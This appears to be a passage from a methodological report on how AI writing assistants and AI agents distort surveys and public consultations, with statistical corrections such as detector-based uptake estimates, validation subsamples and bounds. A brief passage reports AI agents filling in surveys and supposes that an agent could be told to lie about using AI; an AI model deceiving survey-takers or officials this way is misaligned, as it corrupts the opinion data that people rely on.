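The best evidence from real use concerns scientists rather than voters. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. Reviewers had good reasons to be careful, because the conference prohibited AI-generated reviews and senior colleagues could see who had written each one. Even so, the detection program Pangram classed 21 percent of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. The researchers then selected about 9,000 papers that each had one fully human review and one fully AI-generated review.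 The AI-generated reviews gave scores a full point higher on average. They also focused less on clarity and significance, and more on matters such as reproducibility.

If all of that difference were drift, the formula would give a bias of 0.21 × 1, or about 0.2 points, in the conference's average score. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out that AI users received better papers. But lenient or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI, in which case some of the gap would exist even without AI. Still, the result makes it harder to believe that drift disappears when people have something to lose.

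### Low, middle and high estimates

Polls with fixed answers need a slightly different calculation because respondents don't write any text whose meaning could drift. The error in a percentage is the share of answers that came from AI multiplied by how far those answers differ from what the respondents would have chosen themselves.

The low case uses the rate found on Prolific, where ChatGPT helped with a choice, rating or exact answer in half a percent of submissions. For higher cases, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of respondents on seven platforms for signs that a program was completing the survey. In an in-person trial of 211 people, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five most effective tests. Online, the failure rate was 6 percent on Prolific, 19.6 percent on Qualtrics' panel and 41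 percent on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. After allowing for false alarms, the estimated share of respondents using a program is about 4 percent on Prolific and 18 percent on Qualtrics.

These figures are closer to upper limits than to estimates, because a person who looked up or pasted an answer could also fail the tests. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues found automated programs in 1 percent or less of responses outside Mechanical Turk. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis who was not involved in that work, told Retraction Watch that the wider problem includes coordinated fraud by humans (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*). But the tests may miss people who get help with only some answers.

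Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47 for how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. That question is about the behaviour the tests were designed to detect, so the gap is probably wider than on most political issues. The table uses an assumed difference of 20 percentage points throughout.

For public comments, the low case for AI uptake is 9 percent, the share of comments in which the Technology Policy Institute detected any AI in two proceedings dominated by companies and advocacy groups. The high case is 30 percent, from *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes (Student Financial Aid)* (Lambert, 2026), which examined comments to the US Department of Education. A detector made by Lambert's employer, Originality.ai, flagged 215 of 707 comments. The analysis left out another 417 comments, most or all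 of them because they had fewer than 100 words. The middle case, 19 percent, includes those comments and assumes that none of them involved AI. Originality.ai sells the detector, and the study gives no false-alarm rate for these comments.

Lambert also reports that 84 percent of the flagged comments mentioned eligibility for student aid, but gives no matching figure for the human comments, so uptake can't be calculated for each theme, let alone for each side.

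| Published figure | Low | Middle | High | Measured inputs | Assumed inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-choice poll: percentage choosing an answer | 0.1 (0.5% × 20) | 0.8 (4% × 20) | 3.6 (18% × 20) | AI use or test failures on paid survey platforms | All test failures beyond false alarms are AI; answers differ by 20 points |
| Open-ended answers: average position | 0.03 (6% × 4.5 × 0.10) | 0.4 (8% × 4.5) | 4.8 (34% × 14) | 8% suspected use in one small survey; 4.5-point extremity shift; half-standard-deviation shift with a biased assistant | 6% and 34% as shares of answers; 10-point lead; directional shift of 4.5; conversion to 14 points |
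| Public comments: average position | 0.04 (9% × 4.5 × 0.10) | 0.9 (19% × 4.5) | 4.2 (30% × 14) | Detector results; same shifts as above | Detectors are right; no AI in the omitted comments (middle case); same lead, directional shift and conversion as above |
| Public comments: percentage in favour when opinion is evenly split | 2 (one side writes 1.1 times as often) | 10 (1.5 times) | 17 (twice) | None | All the ratios |

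Errors in the second and third rows are in points on the 0–100 scale, and the others are in percentage points. For texts, the low cases assume equal uptake and only an extremity shift, while the middle and high cases assume a directional shift. The high cases also assume generous uptake and an assistant built to take sides, so they are unlikely to describe a typical survey or consultation.

The middle estimates in the first three rows are all below one point, so a pollster with 1,000 respondents could reasonably worry more about who refused to answer. The composition effect in the last row is the largest in every column but has the weakest evidence, because none of its ratios has been measured.

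For the texts themselves, the bias depends more on the direction of the drift than on how many people use AI. Doubling uptake from 19 to 38 percent would double the middle estimate for public comments to 1.7 points. Replacing the directional shift in that estimate with an extremity shift of the same size would reduce it to less than 0.1 points.

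## How can the bias be corrected once the data are in?

The best correction uses direct ratings from a few hundred randomly chosen writers, and it doesn't require knowing who used AI. If nobody collected such ratings, an analyst can use a detector to estimate how many writers used AI and report a range of plausible results. Neither approach can make comments from volunteers a measure of what the public thinks.

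### Estimating uptake with an imperfect detector

A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of AI-assisted texts that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of unaided texts that it leaves alone. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 20 percent of the comments on the congestion charge. It flags 80 percent of the assisted texts and 2 percent of the others, so if uptake is *u*, then 0.20 = 0.80u + 0.02(1 − u). Solving for *u* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

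uptake = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The estimated share of AI-assisted comments here is 0.18 / 0.78, or 23 percent. Of every 1,000 comments, about 231 are AI-assisted. The detector flags 185 of those, misses 46, and wrongly flags 15 unaided comments.

The two error rates are also estimates, so they add uncertainty to the corrected figure. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), which applies the same formula to antibody tests, traces the uncertainty to three sources: the main sample, the study of sensitivity and the study of specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a margin of error that includes all three. With 10,000 comments and a detector tested on 100 assisted and 100 unaided texts, the city's margin would be about 4 points either side of 23 percent. It would fall to about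 1 point if the city knew the error rates exactly. The city would therefore reduce the margin more by testing the detector on additional texts of known origin than by scanning more comments.

Specificity is fairly easy to measure, because any text from before ChatGPT is almost certainly human. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) used answers from four surveys conducted in 2021 for this reason, and a city could use comments from an old consultation. Without this step, a detector's results can suggest that AI text is present when there is none. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the raw estimates of AI text on web pages from before late 2022 were substantially higher than the corrected ones.

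Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because the test texts need to resemble what people submit. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) reports that a detector caught most of the falsified answers but missed several that participants had lightly revised. A city that tests its detector on raw chatbot output will therefore probably overestimate sensitivity and underestimate uptake. If the true sensitivity in the example were 0.50, with the same 20 percent of comments flagged, the estimated uptake would be 38 percent.

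*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) estimates the share of AI-written text in a collection without classifying individual texts. The researchers gave an AI model the instructions that human reviewers of conference papers had received, and compared how often words appeared in the resulting reviews and in human ones. They then calculated which mixture of the two best matched the reviews they wanted to study. A city could do the same with its consultation questions, but it would have to guess how residents prompt their assistants.

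### How well detectors work on survey answers

*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) provides the most relevant test. Its benchmark, ASURRE, pairs human answers from three surveys conducted between 2017 and 2019 with three kinds of AI version. In the first, a model answered each question with no information about the respondent. In the second, a model polished the person's answer. In the third, an AI agent imitated a particular respondent throughout the survey and could skip questions.

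The researchers measured how often a detector gave a random AI response a higher score than a random human one, so guessing would get 50 percent. The best of six existing detectors got 81 to 93 percent on fully generated answers, depending on the survey, but only 64 to 74 percent on polished ones. For the agents, the best result in each test was between 55 and 68 percent.

The poor result for polished answers matters most for measuring opinion, because people who have a view and want help expressing it are likely to use AI to polish their answers. The six detectors did not include Pangram, the commercial program used to produce several of the figures on AI use in public comments and peer reviews, and it may be more accurate on short survey answers.

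Wang and colleagues also built a detector that analyzes a respondent's whole set of answers. It uses the length of the shortest answer, how much the lengths vary, how closely the answers follow the questions, and how many questions the respondent answered. The detector raised the average score for agents from 61 to 75 percent. It needs at least a few answers known to be human, preferably from the same survey. It also needs several open-ended questions, so it would be of little use for a consultation that asks for a single comment.

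Even the better detector is a weak basis for the Rogan–Gladen correction. When Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5 percent of humans, it caught 27.7 percent of the agents, compared with 12 percent for the best existing detectors. The denominator of the formula is then 0.277 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.227 for the better detector and 0.07 for the existing ones. If chance raised the flagged share by one percentage point, the estimate of uptake would rise by about 4.4 points with the better detector and about 14 points with the existing ones.

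A low flagged share can also mislead. If it is below the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative estimate of uptake. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero in a similar calculation, but that zero is not evidence that nobody used AI. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses an automated checker that missed most errors and notes that a rate near zero from such a tool is almost no evidence about the true rate.

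Sensitivity also depends on which assistant people used. Among fully generated answers to the mental health survey in ASURRE, one detector caught 94 percent of those written by Qwen3.5 but 60 percent of those written by Gemini 3 Flash. An analyst who measured the detector's sensitivity on one model and applied it to text from the other would misestimate uptake.

The same problem affects comparisons between supporters and opponents, which analysts need because the bias in an average depends on uptake on each side. Suppose 20 percent of each side used AI, but the detector catches 80 percent of the supporters' assisted texts and 60 percent of the opponents'. An analyst who assumes it catches 70 percent on both sides will estimate uptake at 23 percent among supporters and 17 percent among opponents, even though the true rates are equal. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge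 Estimation*, found a worse case in which an AI judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. Applying the judge's error rates for one model to both gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

### Why deleting flagged texts can make things worse

Most of the people who wrote the flagged comments may be real residents with real opinions, so deleting their comments can distort the result. In the earlier case, 55 percent of comments favoured the charge, and supporters used AI for 50 percent of their comments and opponents for 18 percent. Using the detector described above, the city would delete 2,255 of the 5,500 supporting comments and about 720 of the 4,500 opposing ones. Only 46 percent of the remaining comments would favour the charge, so the deletions would turn a majority for it into a majority against it. The drift that the city was trying to remove had shifted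 the average by only 0.87 points.

Deleting flagged responses can also remove some groups of people more than others. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which detectors disproportionately flagged essays by non-native English speakers. Their own detector flagged non-native speakers less often than native speakers in two surveys. It flagged them more often in the third, but only ten respondents in that survey could be identified as non-native speakers, too few to conclude anything.

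Wang and colleagues advise researchers to have a person review flagged responses instead of rejecting them automatically. They simulated surveys in which 5 percent of respondents were AI agents and looked at the ten most suspicious respondents in each. On average, about seven of the ten were human.

The city can appropriately delete a response when it has evidence that no person endorses it, such as submission data that no real user of the form could have produced. A text detector can't provide that evidence, because an AI assistant may write the same paragraph for a resident who agrees with it and for a bot.

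### Asking a random subsample

A *validation subsample* is a random part of the responses for which the researcher also has the writer's direct rating. Suppose the city has 10,000 texts, and coders place them at 61 on average. For a random 400 of the writers, the city also has a 0–100 rating. Those ratings are on average 3 points lower than the coded positions of the same people's texts. The city subtracts that gap from the overall average:

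corrected average = average coded position of all texts − average gap in the subsample = 61 − 3 = 58

The gaps have a standard deviation of 15 across people, so the margin of error is 1.96 × 15 / √400, or about 1.5 points. The corrected average is between roughly 56.5 and 59.5.

If ratings have a standard deviation of 28, averaging the 400 ratings alone would give a margin of error of about 2.7 points, and the city would need some 1,400 ratings to reduce it to 1.5. The texts help because they explain much of the variation between people, so the city only needs the ratings to measure the gap.

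This method requires no AI detector and no estimate of how many people used AI. It also corrects more than the drift AI causes, because the 3 points include the coders' mistakes and whatever people fail to convey when they write unaided. That helps if the city wants the right average, but the 3 points don't measure the effect of AI alone. To measure that, the city would have to compare the gap among people who wrote with AI to the gap among similar people who wrote without it.

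Survey statisticians call this calculation the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to medians, other quantiles and regressions, using a machine-learning model's predictions in place of the coded texts. The paper's margin of error includes a second term for chance variation in the large sample. This term applies only if the 10,000 writers are themselves a sample from a larger group, and in the example it would raise the margin from 1.5 to about 1.6 points.

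How many labels the method saves depends on how good the predictions are. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels with an image model, and 449 without it, to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. In a study of gene expression, the numbers were 764 with a model and 900 without.

If coders read the texts badly, the gaps could vary more than the ratings do, and the correction would be less precise than the 400 ratings alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that prevents this by multiplying the coded positions by a weight. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight. Because a weight of zero ignores the texts, a well-chosen weight makes the variance no larger than that of the ratings alone.

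*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) tested the approach on large American surveys. Averages based only on a language model's predictions of people's answers were off by as much as 1.37 standard deviations. After correction, the typical difference from the survey average was about 0.04 standard deviations. The correction uses the survey's own answers, so the corrected figure was always likely to be close to the survey average, which makes the large uncorrected errors the more informative result.

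### What the subsample has to satisfy

The researcher must control who gets into the subsample. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version *design-based supervised learning*, which assumes that every text had a known chance of selection above zero. If 400 writers are drawn from 10,000, that chance is 4 percent, so each sampled writer's gap counts for 25 writers. The method works no matter how biased the coding is.

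Writers don't all need the same chance of being asked for a rating. The city would do better to use its detector to set those chances than to delete texts. If the detector flags 2,000 of the 10,000 texts, the city could ask for ratings from 10 percent of the flagged writers and 2.5 percent of the others, or 200 people from each group. It would then weight each flagged person's gap by 10 and each unflagged person's by 40. The estimate would be unbiased even if the detector were useless, and more precise if the flagged texts had the most variable gaps.

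Design-based supervised learning produces a corrected value for each text. Researchers can use these values in a regression, for example to test whether support for the charge falls with distance from the city centre. Prediction-powered inference can also be used for regression. Its standard form assumes that the people with ratings and the people without them come from the same population, which random selection guarantees.

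Accurate coding does not replace either method. Egami and colleagues used a language model to label texts for misinformation, and 77.6 percent of its labels were correct. The resulting estimate of misinformation's prevalence was biased by 9 percentage points, and its 95 percent margin of error included the true figure in fewer than 1 percent of simulations. With 100 expert labels, design-based supervised learning removed almost all the bias, and the margin of error included the true figure 96 percent of the time.

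In that study, experts provided the correct answers by reading the texts. Correcting for drift requires the writer's own rating instead. If an assistant has shifted the opinion a text expresses from 60 to 70, a careful expert will rate the text 70, and the correction will leave the error in place.

### Correcting counts of supporters and opponents

An extremity shift can leave the average right but the counts wrong. To correct the counts, the city needs to know how coders place the texts of people who rate themselves as supporters, neutral or opponents. In this invented example, the subsample contains 200 supporters, 80 neutrals and 120 opponents:

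| How coders place the text | Writer is a supporter (%) | Writer is neutral (%) | Writer is an opponent (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporter | 90 | 30 | 5 |
| Neutral | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Opponent | 5 | 20 | 90 |

Suppose coders place 52.5 percent of all 10,000 texts as supporting, 14 percent as neutral and 33.5 percent as opposed. Each figure is a mixture of the three groups. For supporters, 52.5 = 0.90 × supporters + 0.30 × neutrals + 0.05 × opponents, and the other two rows give similar equations. Solving the three together, which is called inverting the matrix, gives 50 percent supporters, 20 percent neutrals and 30 percent opponents. The coding had therefore understated the share of neutral writers by nearly a third. With only two categories, this method is the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction.

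The result is sensitive to small groups in the subsample, such as the 80 people in the middle column. If coders recognise 40 percent of neutral writers rather than 50, the estimated neutral share rises from 20 to about 26 percent. The direct ratings are also less reliable here than in an average. A person who answers 58 this week might answer 62 next week, and if the neutral category ends at 60, the method will treat that temporary change as a difference in opinion.

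An alternative, the *calibration estimator*, uses the table to estimate how many people in each coded group actually hold each view. Of the 210 people in the subsample whose texts coders placed as supporting, 180 were supporters, so the city counts 180/210 of all such texts as support, and does the same for the other groups. Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021) report in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* that this gives a smaller average error than inversion when the subsample is a random sample of the population being measured, at least with two categories.

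That advantage can disappear if the city reuses an old subsample. Suppose that in next year's consultation only 35 percent of writers support the charge and 45 percent oppose it, while coders make the same kinds of mistakes as before. Last year's calibration figures would show a false tie at 40 percent, while inversion would recover the correct 35 and 45 percent. For two categories, Meertens and colleagues prove that if coders correctly classify at most 90 percent of the responses in each category, calibration misses at least 36 percent of any real change.

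Lee and colleagues reach the same conclusion and show that the simple difference estimator has this weakness too. So a city with a new random subsample should use calibration or the difference estimator, and a city that must rely on last year's subsample should use inversion. Inversion still assumes that supporters' texts read as they did last year, which is doubtful if the supporters have new AI assistants.

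### Treating the assistant as a cluster

Survey researchers can account for interviewers' effects on answers with a *multilevel model*, which estimates an effect for each interviewer while assuming that the effects come from a common distribution. The city can do the same with AI assistants if it knows which one each person in the subsample used. The model splits the gap between each person's text and rating into an overall average, an amount specific to the assistant, and a remainder specific to the person.

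The benefit is greatest for assistants with few users. Suppose the average gap is 3 points overall but 9 points among the 12 people who used a particular assistant. That difference could easily be chance. If the standard deviation is 15 points for individual gaps and 2.5 points for the true averages of different assistants, the model gives an assistant's own average a weight of n / (n + 15² / 2.5²), where n is its number of users. For this assistant the weight is 12/48, or 25 percent, so the model estimates a gap of 3 + 0.25 × 6 = 4.5 points. With 240 users, the weight would be 87 percent.

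People with different politics may choose different assistants, but subtracting each person's own rating from the rating of their text removes most of the political difference between the texts. The statistical model should also let each assistant affect supporters and opponents differently. Otherwise, a shift in how extreme the texts are will cancel out in the average, because it moves the two groups in opposite directions.

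The city doesn't need this model to correct the total. A random subsample contains users of every assistant in roughly the right proportions, so the measured gap includes the shared errors and the 1.5-point margin needs no design effect. The model is useful for smaller groups, such as one neighbourhood, or when the mix of assistants changes during the consultation. It works poorly with very few assistants, because three, for example, give little information about how much assistants differ in general. In that case a separate average for each assistant is simpler and doesn't depend on a poor estimate of that variation.

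### Reporting a range when there are no ratings

Without direct ratings, the city can still report the range of averages consistent with stated assumptions. For example, it could start with the published average of 61 and assume that uptake is at most 27 percent, the upper end of the detector estimate above.

| Assumption about the assisted texts | Range for the average held opinion |
| --- | --- |
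| Average drift of at most 4.5 points in either direction | 59.8 to 62.2 |
| Average drift of at most 14 points in either direction | 57.2 to 64.8 |
| None: their writers could be anywhere from 0 to 100 | 44.5 to 71.5 |

The first two ranges are uptake multiplied by drift. None of the three ranges includes sampling error or any gap between unaided texts and their writers' opinions. The 4.5-point figure is the extremity shift from the British experiment, and its use here assumes that the whole shift was in one direction. The 14-point figure comes from an assistant built to favor one side.

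The last row uses a method that the economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski developed for contaminated data, and which *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) applies to medical trials. The method discards the contaminated answers and lets the missing values take any possible value. The calculation here assumes that the city knows which texts are assisted and that those texts average 61, like the rest. The width of the range is uptake times the length of the scale, here 27 points. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) gives the same rule for missing answers in general and shows that the range cannot be narrowed without further assumptions.

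A 27-point range is too wide to guide many decisions, but it shows how much of the precision in the first row comes from assumptions about drift. *Bounding MrP* (2026) recommends ranges for this purpose in a related problem, estimating opinion in small areas from incomplete census data. It also warns that a range gives no reason to prefer its middle to its ends.

The city can also calculate how much drift would overturn its conclusion. For the true average to be 50, the assisted texts would have to be off by 11 / 0.27, or about 41 points on average. No experiment has found a drift close to that, so the city could safely say that commenters lean towards the charge. It could not say so if the published average were 51, because a drift of 4 points would be enough.

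### When correction fails

Low response is the most common threat to a validation subsample. Suppose the city asks 400 writers for a rating but only 100 answer, and their average gap is 3 points. The right correction is 0.75 points if the 300 who didn't answer had no gap, and 5.25 points if their average gap was 6. The corrected average could therefore be anywhere from about 56 to 60 before allowing for sampling error. Contacting 1,600 people to get 400 answers would reduce the sampling error but not this uncertainty.

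The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, has shown that checking with commenters is possible on a large scale. It took a random sample of comments on federal rules from 2013 to 2017 and emailed people two questions, including whether they had submitted the comment. Depending on the agency, an estimated 48 to 87 percent confirmed that they had and 5 to 30 percent said they had not, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The survey is far better evidence than the five replies that the Southern California air district received. But at eight of the ten agencies most comments had no email address, so the results don't cover most of the people who commented there.

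If an assistant changed a writer's mind, a correction based on a follow-up survey will recover her present opinion and not her earlier one.

Corrections go out of date when companies release new models. If last year's gap was 3 points and a new model has reduced it to 1, subtracting 3 leaves the average 2 points too low, whereas making no correction would leave it only 1 point too high. A new model can also be released in the middle of a consultation. A subsample drawn from the whole comment period will include comments from before and after the release in the right proportion, but one drawn in the first week will not.

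The most serious limit is that a validation subsample cannot correct for who chooses to comment. In the city that favours the charge by 55 to 45 but where opponents comment twice as often, even a perfect subsample would show only that 62 percent of comments come from opponents, although just 45 percent of the city opposes the charge.

Weighting the comments by age or neighbourhood would help only if, within each group, the people who comment have the same opinions as those who don't. People often comment because of their opinion, so this is unlikely. If the city knew that opponents commented twice as often as supporters, it could halve their weight and recover the 55 percent, but it can't learn that from the comments without also asking people who never commented.

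## How can opinions be collected so that less needs correcting?

A pollster or agency can avoid much of the problem by asking people for a direct rating before they write, and by not using the texts to count opinions. Attempts to change how people write with AI have worked less well. Warnings had no detectable effect, and the only method that clearly reduced drift also made writers like the AI's drafts less.

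### Asking for a rating first

The city could ask at the top of its comment form how much people support the congestion charge, on a scale from 0 to 100. The resident answers 60 and then writes her comment with whatever help she likes. The city averages the ratings and reads the comments for people's reasons. If her assistant makes her sound like a 70, the average still uses her 60. The question takes a few seconds to answer, and it gives the city a rating from everyone who comments instead of from a subsample.

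The rating has to come before the writing because an assistant's suggestions can change people's opinions as they write. People who have just chosen a number may write to justify it, so their comments might contain fewer second thoughts, but that seems acceptable in exchange for a rating that the assistant can't have influenced.

A more serious drawback is that a numerical rating is very easy to fake. The bots in the British vaping consultation answered only multiple-choice questions, so a rating on an open web form needs more protection against fabricated responses than a written answer does. A rating might also encourage residents to treat the consultation as a vote. The city should explain next to the question that it won't base its decision on the average rating.

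The city could also tell people that two or three bullet points are enough. In the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI drafts written from bullet points made writers look more extreme than any other kind of draft did. If the city accepts bullet points, a resident who finds writing hard has less reason to have a model expand them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Asking how people used AI

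After the comment, the form can ask whether the writer used AI and, if so, whether it corrected the language, suggested arguments, drafted from notes or wrote the whole text. A single yes-or-no question would not distinguish correcting a comma from suggesting an argument. Answers to the more detailed question would help the city compare drift between kinds of help, but they would probably understate how many people used AI.

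Xu and Malkin ended their survey about drones by asking participants whether they had used AI, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. All 150 participants on Prolific said no, including five whose copying and pasting suggested that they had. In the standard survey on Mechanical Turk, 19 of 49 participants said yes, but the researchers suspected 41 of using it.

A form can also record when people paste text. Xu and Malkin found this more useful than the question, but a pasted paragraph looks the same in the record whether the writer composed it in Word or got it from ChatGPT. They also recorded keystrokes, which they disclosed to participants beforehand in a consent form. On a government website, such monitoring could put off people who already distrust the government, which would make the comments less representative. This objection applies more strongly to their last resort,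 making participants record their screens.

### Requests and restrictions

Asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin gave 50 Prolific participants an extra page explaining that the researchers needed "real opinions of real people", and asked them to agree to work without AI. The researchers suspected none of them of using AI, compared with four of the 50 who didn't see that page.

The result is encouraging but weak. Even if the request had no effect, all four suspected users would fall in the same group about 12 percent of the time. With no suspected users among 50 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. Reliably detecting a fall from 8 to 4 percent would take roughly 550 people in each group. The researchers also did not know for certain who used AI, and someone who had just promised not to use it might have typed out a chatbot's answer instead of pasting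 it.

Asking people not to use AI had a clearer effect on AI agents, which are programs that can operate a web browser and fill in a survey by themselves. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity to complete the survey. The agents finished 38 of 90 attempts at the ordinary version and 7 of 90 at the version with the request. Perplexity's agent completed all seven, and each time it selected an answer saying that it might use AI. Newer agents may behave differently, and a user could instruct one to lie.

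Blocking copy and paste worked badly. Xu and Malkin tried it with 51 people on Mechanical Turk, and 29 percent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. About 14 percent of the responses contained no record of typing, which suggests that those participants had disabled the code that blocked pasting. At least 27.5 percent may still have used AI. This figure can't be compared with the 84 percent suspected in the unrestricted survey, because the researchers had to use different signs of AI use.

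Xu and Malkin conclude that the block lowered the quality of the data, although their main text gives no comparable figure for useless answers in the unrestricted group. They suspect that it would work better on other platforms. A block would also stop residents from carefully writing comments in another program and pasting them in, and it would make the form harder for some people with disabilities to use. A request has almost no drawbacks in a survey, so it is the better choice there. In a public consultation, however, even a request could discourage people who need an assistant to take part at all. Asking participants what kind of help they had would be fairer.

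### Warning writers about drift

Röttger and colleagues tested warnings in a follow-up study of 669 British writers in late 2025. Some writers saw a pop-up that mentioned effects most people dislike, such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Others saw one about effects most people welcome, such as clearer writing, and a third group saw both. Writers had to acknowledge the message before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own.

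None of the messages had a statistically significant effect on writers' behaviour. Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1 percent of the AI paragraphs and preferred 57.8 percent of them to their own. The study is good evidence against a large effect, but with only 154 to 185 writers in each group, it could easily have missed a change of about five percentage points in how often people edited.

The warnings may have been too general to act on. They told writers that AI tends to exaggerate, but not whether their own paragraph did. A form could instead show the resident that she rated her support at 60 but readers would probably place her comment at 74, and ask whether she wants to change the text. No one has tested this, and a prediction for a single text would often be off by several points.

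### Choosing a more faithful draft

Röttger and colleagues then tried to reduce the extremity shift by changing the assistant's output. In this study, 769 writers each supplied bullet points on three propositions. For one proposition, the model wrote a paragraph in the usual way. For another, the researchers gave it an extra 113-word instruction, explaining that AI makes people seem more extreme and telling it to preserve the writer's stance. For the third, they had it write several drafts and used two other models to choose between them.

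Telling the assistant to preserve the writer's position reduced the extremity shift from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The instruction may help a little, but the evidence is too weak to rely on it.

Choosing between drafts cut the shift to 3.4 points. The system used two models trained on readers' ratings from the main experiment. One predicted from the bullet points where readers would have placed the writer's own paragraph, and the other predicted where they would place each AI draft. The system then picked the draft whose predicted distance from the midpoint of the scale was closest to the distance predicted for the writer's own paragraph.

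The system penalized exaggeration more heavily than moderation. Each point by which a draft was too extreme added 0.688 to its penalty, and each point by which it was too moderate added 0.448. These weights are the shares of writers in the main experiment who objected to each kind of error. Suppose the resident's own paragraph would read as 64, and the best two drafts would read as 61 and 66. The draft at 61 is three points too moderate, so its penalty is 3 × 0.448 = 1.34. The draft at 66 is two points too extreme, so its penalty is 2 × 0.688 = 1.38. The resident gets the draft at 61 because its penalty is lower.

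The formula uses only the distance from 50, so a draft that read as 36 would count as a perfect match for a writer at 64, even though it argues for the other side. This should rarely matter, since models seldom reverse a position they have been given, but a version for public use should compare the actual positions. It could also aim to match the writer's own rating. The tested system aimed to match her unaided paragraph, which may misrepresent her views.

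Writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 58.9 percent of cases with the ordinary drafts, but in only 48.8 percent with the drafts selected to be more faithful. This is probably because readers tend to see the same paragraphs as extreme, confident and clear, so when the system rejected the most extreme drafts, it also rejected many of the most confident and clearest ones. AI's boosts to how confident and how clear writers seemed both shrank by about 27 percent. The boost shrank less for qualities less closely tied to extremity, such as how knowledgeable writers seemed, where it fell by 17 percent.

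Part of the drop in popularity may have a simpler cause. The system asked the model for five drafts at a time, and a paragraph written as one of five may be worse than one written alone. If so, producing the drafts differently could recover some of it.

As Röttger and colleagues point out, AI companies have little reason to adopt a method that makes their product less popular. The city could build such an assistant into its own form, but residents could still paste in a ChatGPT draft they liked better. Some residents would also reasonably object to a government supplying the words for comments on its own proposal.

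### Checking who sent a comment

Fabricated responses need different safeguards, because there is no writer whose drift could be reduced. The air quality agency in Southern California is considering human verification for every submission, according to Planning Magazine. A test that a person is present would stop a simple script but not a campaign worker submitting letters under other people's names.

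The planning researcher Nader Afzalan suggests asking commenters for their ZIP code or about their stake in the decision, such as whether someone commenting on bike lanes cycles regularly. The answers help an agency see whom it is hearing from and reveal little about each commenter. But they are weak protection against forgery, because anyone can type a ZIP code, and the forged emails in the San Francisco Bay Area already carried the names of real residents.

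An official identity document would be much harder to fake, but requiring one would exclude some of the people an agency most needs to hear from. A tenant may not want her landlord to find her complaint, and an immigrant may not want to give the government his address. Afzalan proposes that agencies check who people are and then let them comment anonymously. That would protect the tenant from her landlord, but the immigrant would still have to trust the agency with his details.

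Confirmation messages are less intrusive. The city emails each commenter a copy of the comment and asks them to click a link if they sent it. If a campaign has used a real resident's name and email address without permission, the resident finds out and can object. A genuine commenter also gets a second chance to read what her AI assistant wrote. The method fails if the campaign controls the email address, and it can't reach the many commenters who don't give one.

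The city should send the message immediately, since the Southern California agency's later check drew too few replies to be conclusive. Many comments will still go unconfirmed, and counting only the confirmed ones can create a new error. If 1,000 supporters and 1,000 opponents write in, all of them genuine, but 60 percent of the supporters and 40 percent of the opponents click the link, the confirmed comments will show 60 percent support instead of 50. It would be safer to keep the unconfirmed comments on the record and report them separately.

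### Reporting campaigns and arguments separately

A single total doesn't show whether 10,000 people wrote independently or at one organisation's request. The city could publish separate figures for individual comments, campaign letters and petition signatures, and name the organiser of each campaign. It could do this without dismissing the people who signed.

Marcum and Haddad found that the government had removed the question on Regulations.gov about how many people a submission represented. This stopped people from inflating the totals, but a petition with 10,000 genuine signatures presumably now counts as one submission. A separate, labelled figure for claimed signatures would have kept the information without mixing it into the total. The change doesn't affect agencies with their own comment systems, which, according to Marcum and Paine, include the Federal Communications Commission and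 the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Campaign letters will become harder to separate out as AI gives each one different wording. The city can ask commenters whether an organisation invited them to write or supplied the text, and it can require companies that submit letters in bulk to name their client. Honest campaigns would probably comply, but the city would have to catch dishonest ones in other ways, such as by checking for shared email addresses.

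Agencies can list the distinct arguments in public comments, each with the evidence offered for it and the agency's reply. A thousand comments that make the same objection in different words then add only one entry to the list. The agency doesn't need to know who wrote a comment or whether AI helped, so this approach protects anonymous commenters and people who struggle with writing. It also fits how US law already requires agencies to treat comments.

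An agency shouldn't judge opposition by the number of arguments on the list. AI models can produce a dozen objections as easily as one, so counting them would reward a different kind of flooding. A flood of plausible but empty arguments would still take staff time to read.

### New rules in California and Washington

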